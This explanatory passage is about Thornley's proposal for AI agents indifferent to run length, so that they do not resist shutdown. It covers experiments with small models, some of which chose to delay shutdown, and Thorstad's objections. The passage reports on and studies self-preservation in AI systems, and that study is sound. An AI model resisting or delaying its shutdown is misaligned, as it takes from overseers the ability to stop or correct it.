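The training tasks involved no chances of shutdown, so the models applied what they had learned to a new kind of problem. But the theory predicts that the agent will never accept a lower score to influence when it is shut down. A system that always takes its most likely option would almost never do this, while one that picks options according to their probabilities would still do it in more than a fifth of cases. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when this improved the score for both lengths. It may have partly learned to leave the shutdown time alone, which the researchers didn't intend. Both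 models are small, and they chose between written options without facing a real shutdown.

The proposal also depends on resistance having a downside for the agent. Thornley proves that his agent never resists shutdown when every way of resisting makes things worse for at least one possible run length and better for none. The proof doesn't apply if resisting has no downside. When Cullen and colleagues let the models delay shutdown without penalty, Qwen was close to indifferent about whether to delay it.

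Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button and collect a coin worth 4 in a longer one. An agent that always presses the button gets 4, but one that presses it half the time averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Thornley answers that a capable agent in the real world never knows for certain when it will be shut down, so it won't choose at random between a shorter and a longer run. It will take the risk of shutdown as given and keep working, as a person does with the risk of death. That removes much of the loss, but the agent still won't make a small sacrifice to keep running, even when its user would want it to, as with the extra half point for the mayor's speech.

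Thorstad also doubts that we need such agents. A dog that wants to eat something off the pavement may still drop it when its owner says so. Likewise, a machine that would rather keep running could prefer to stop when someone asks, especially if it takes the request as a sign of danger. Thornley would welcome such a machine, but he thinks we may fail to build one, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human wishes. A lack of preference between shorter and longer runs is simpler, and trainers can easily see how long a run lasted. He therefore offers it as a third line of defence, in case a system doesn't share our goals and can't be relied on not to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of preference might be just as hard to instil as good values, and they plan to compare how well each carries over to new situations.
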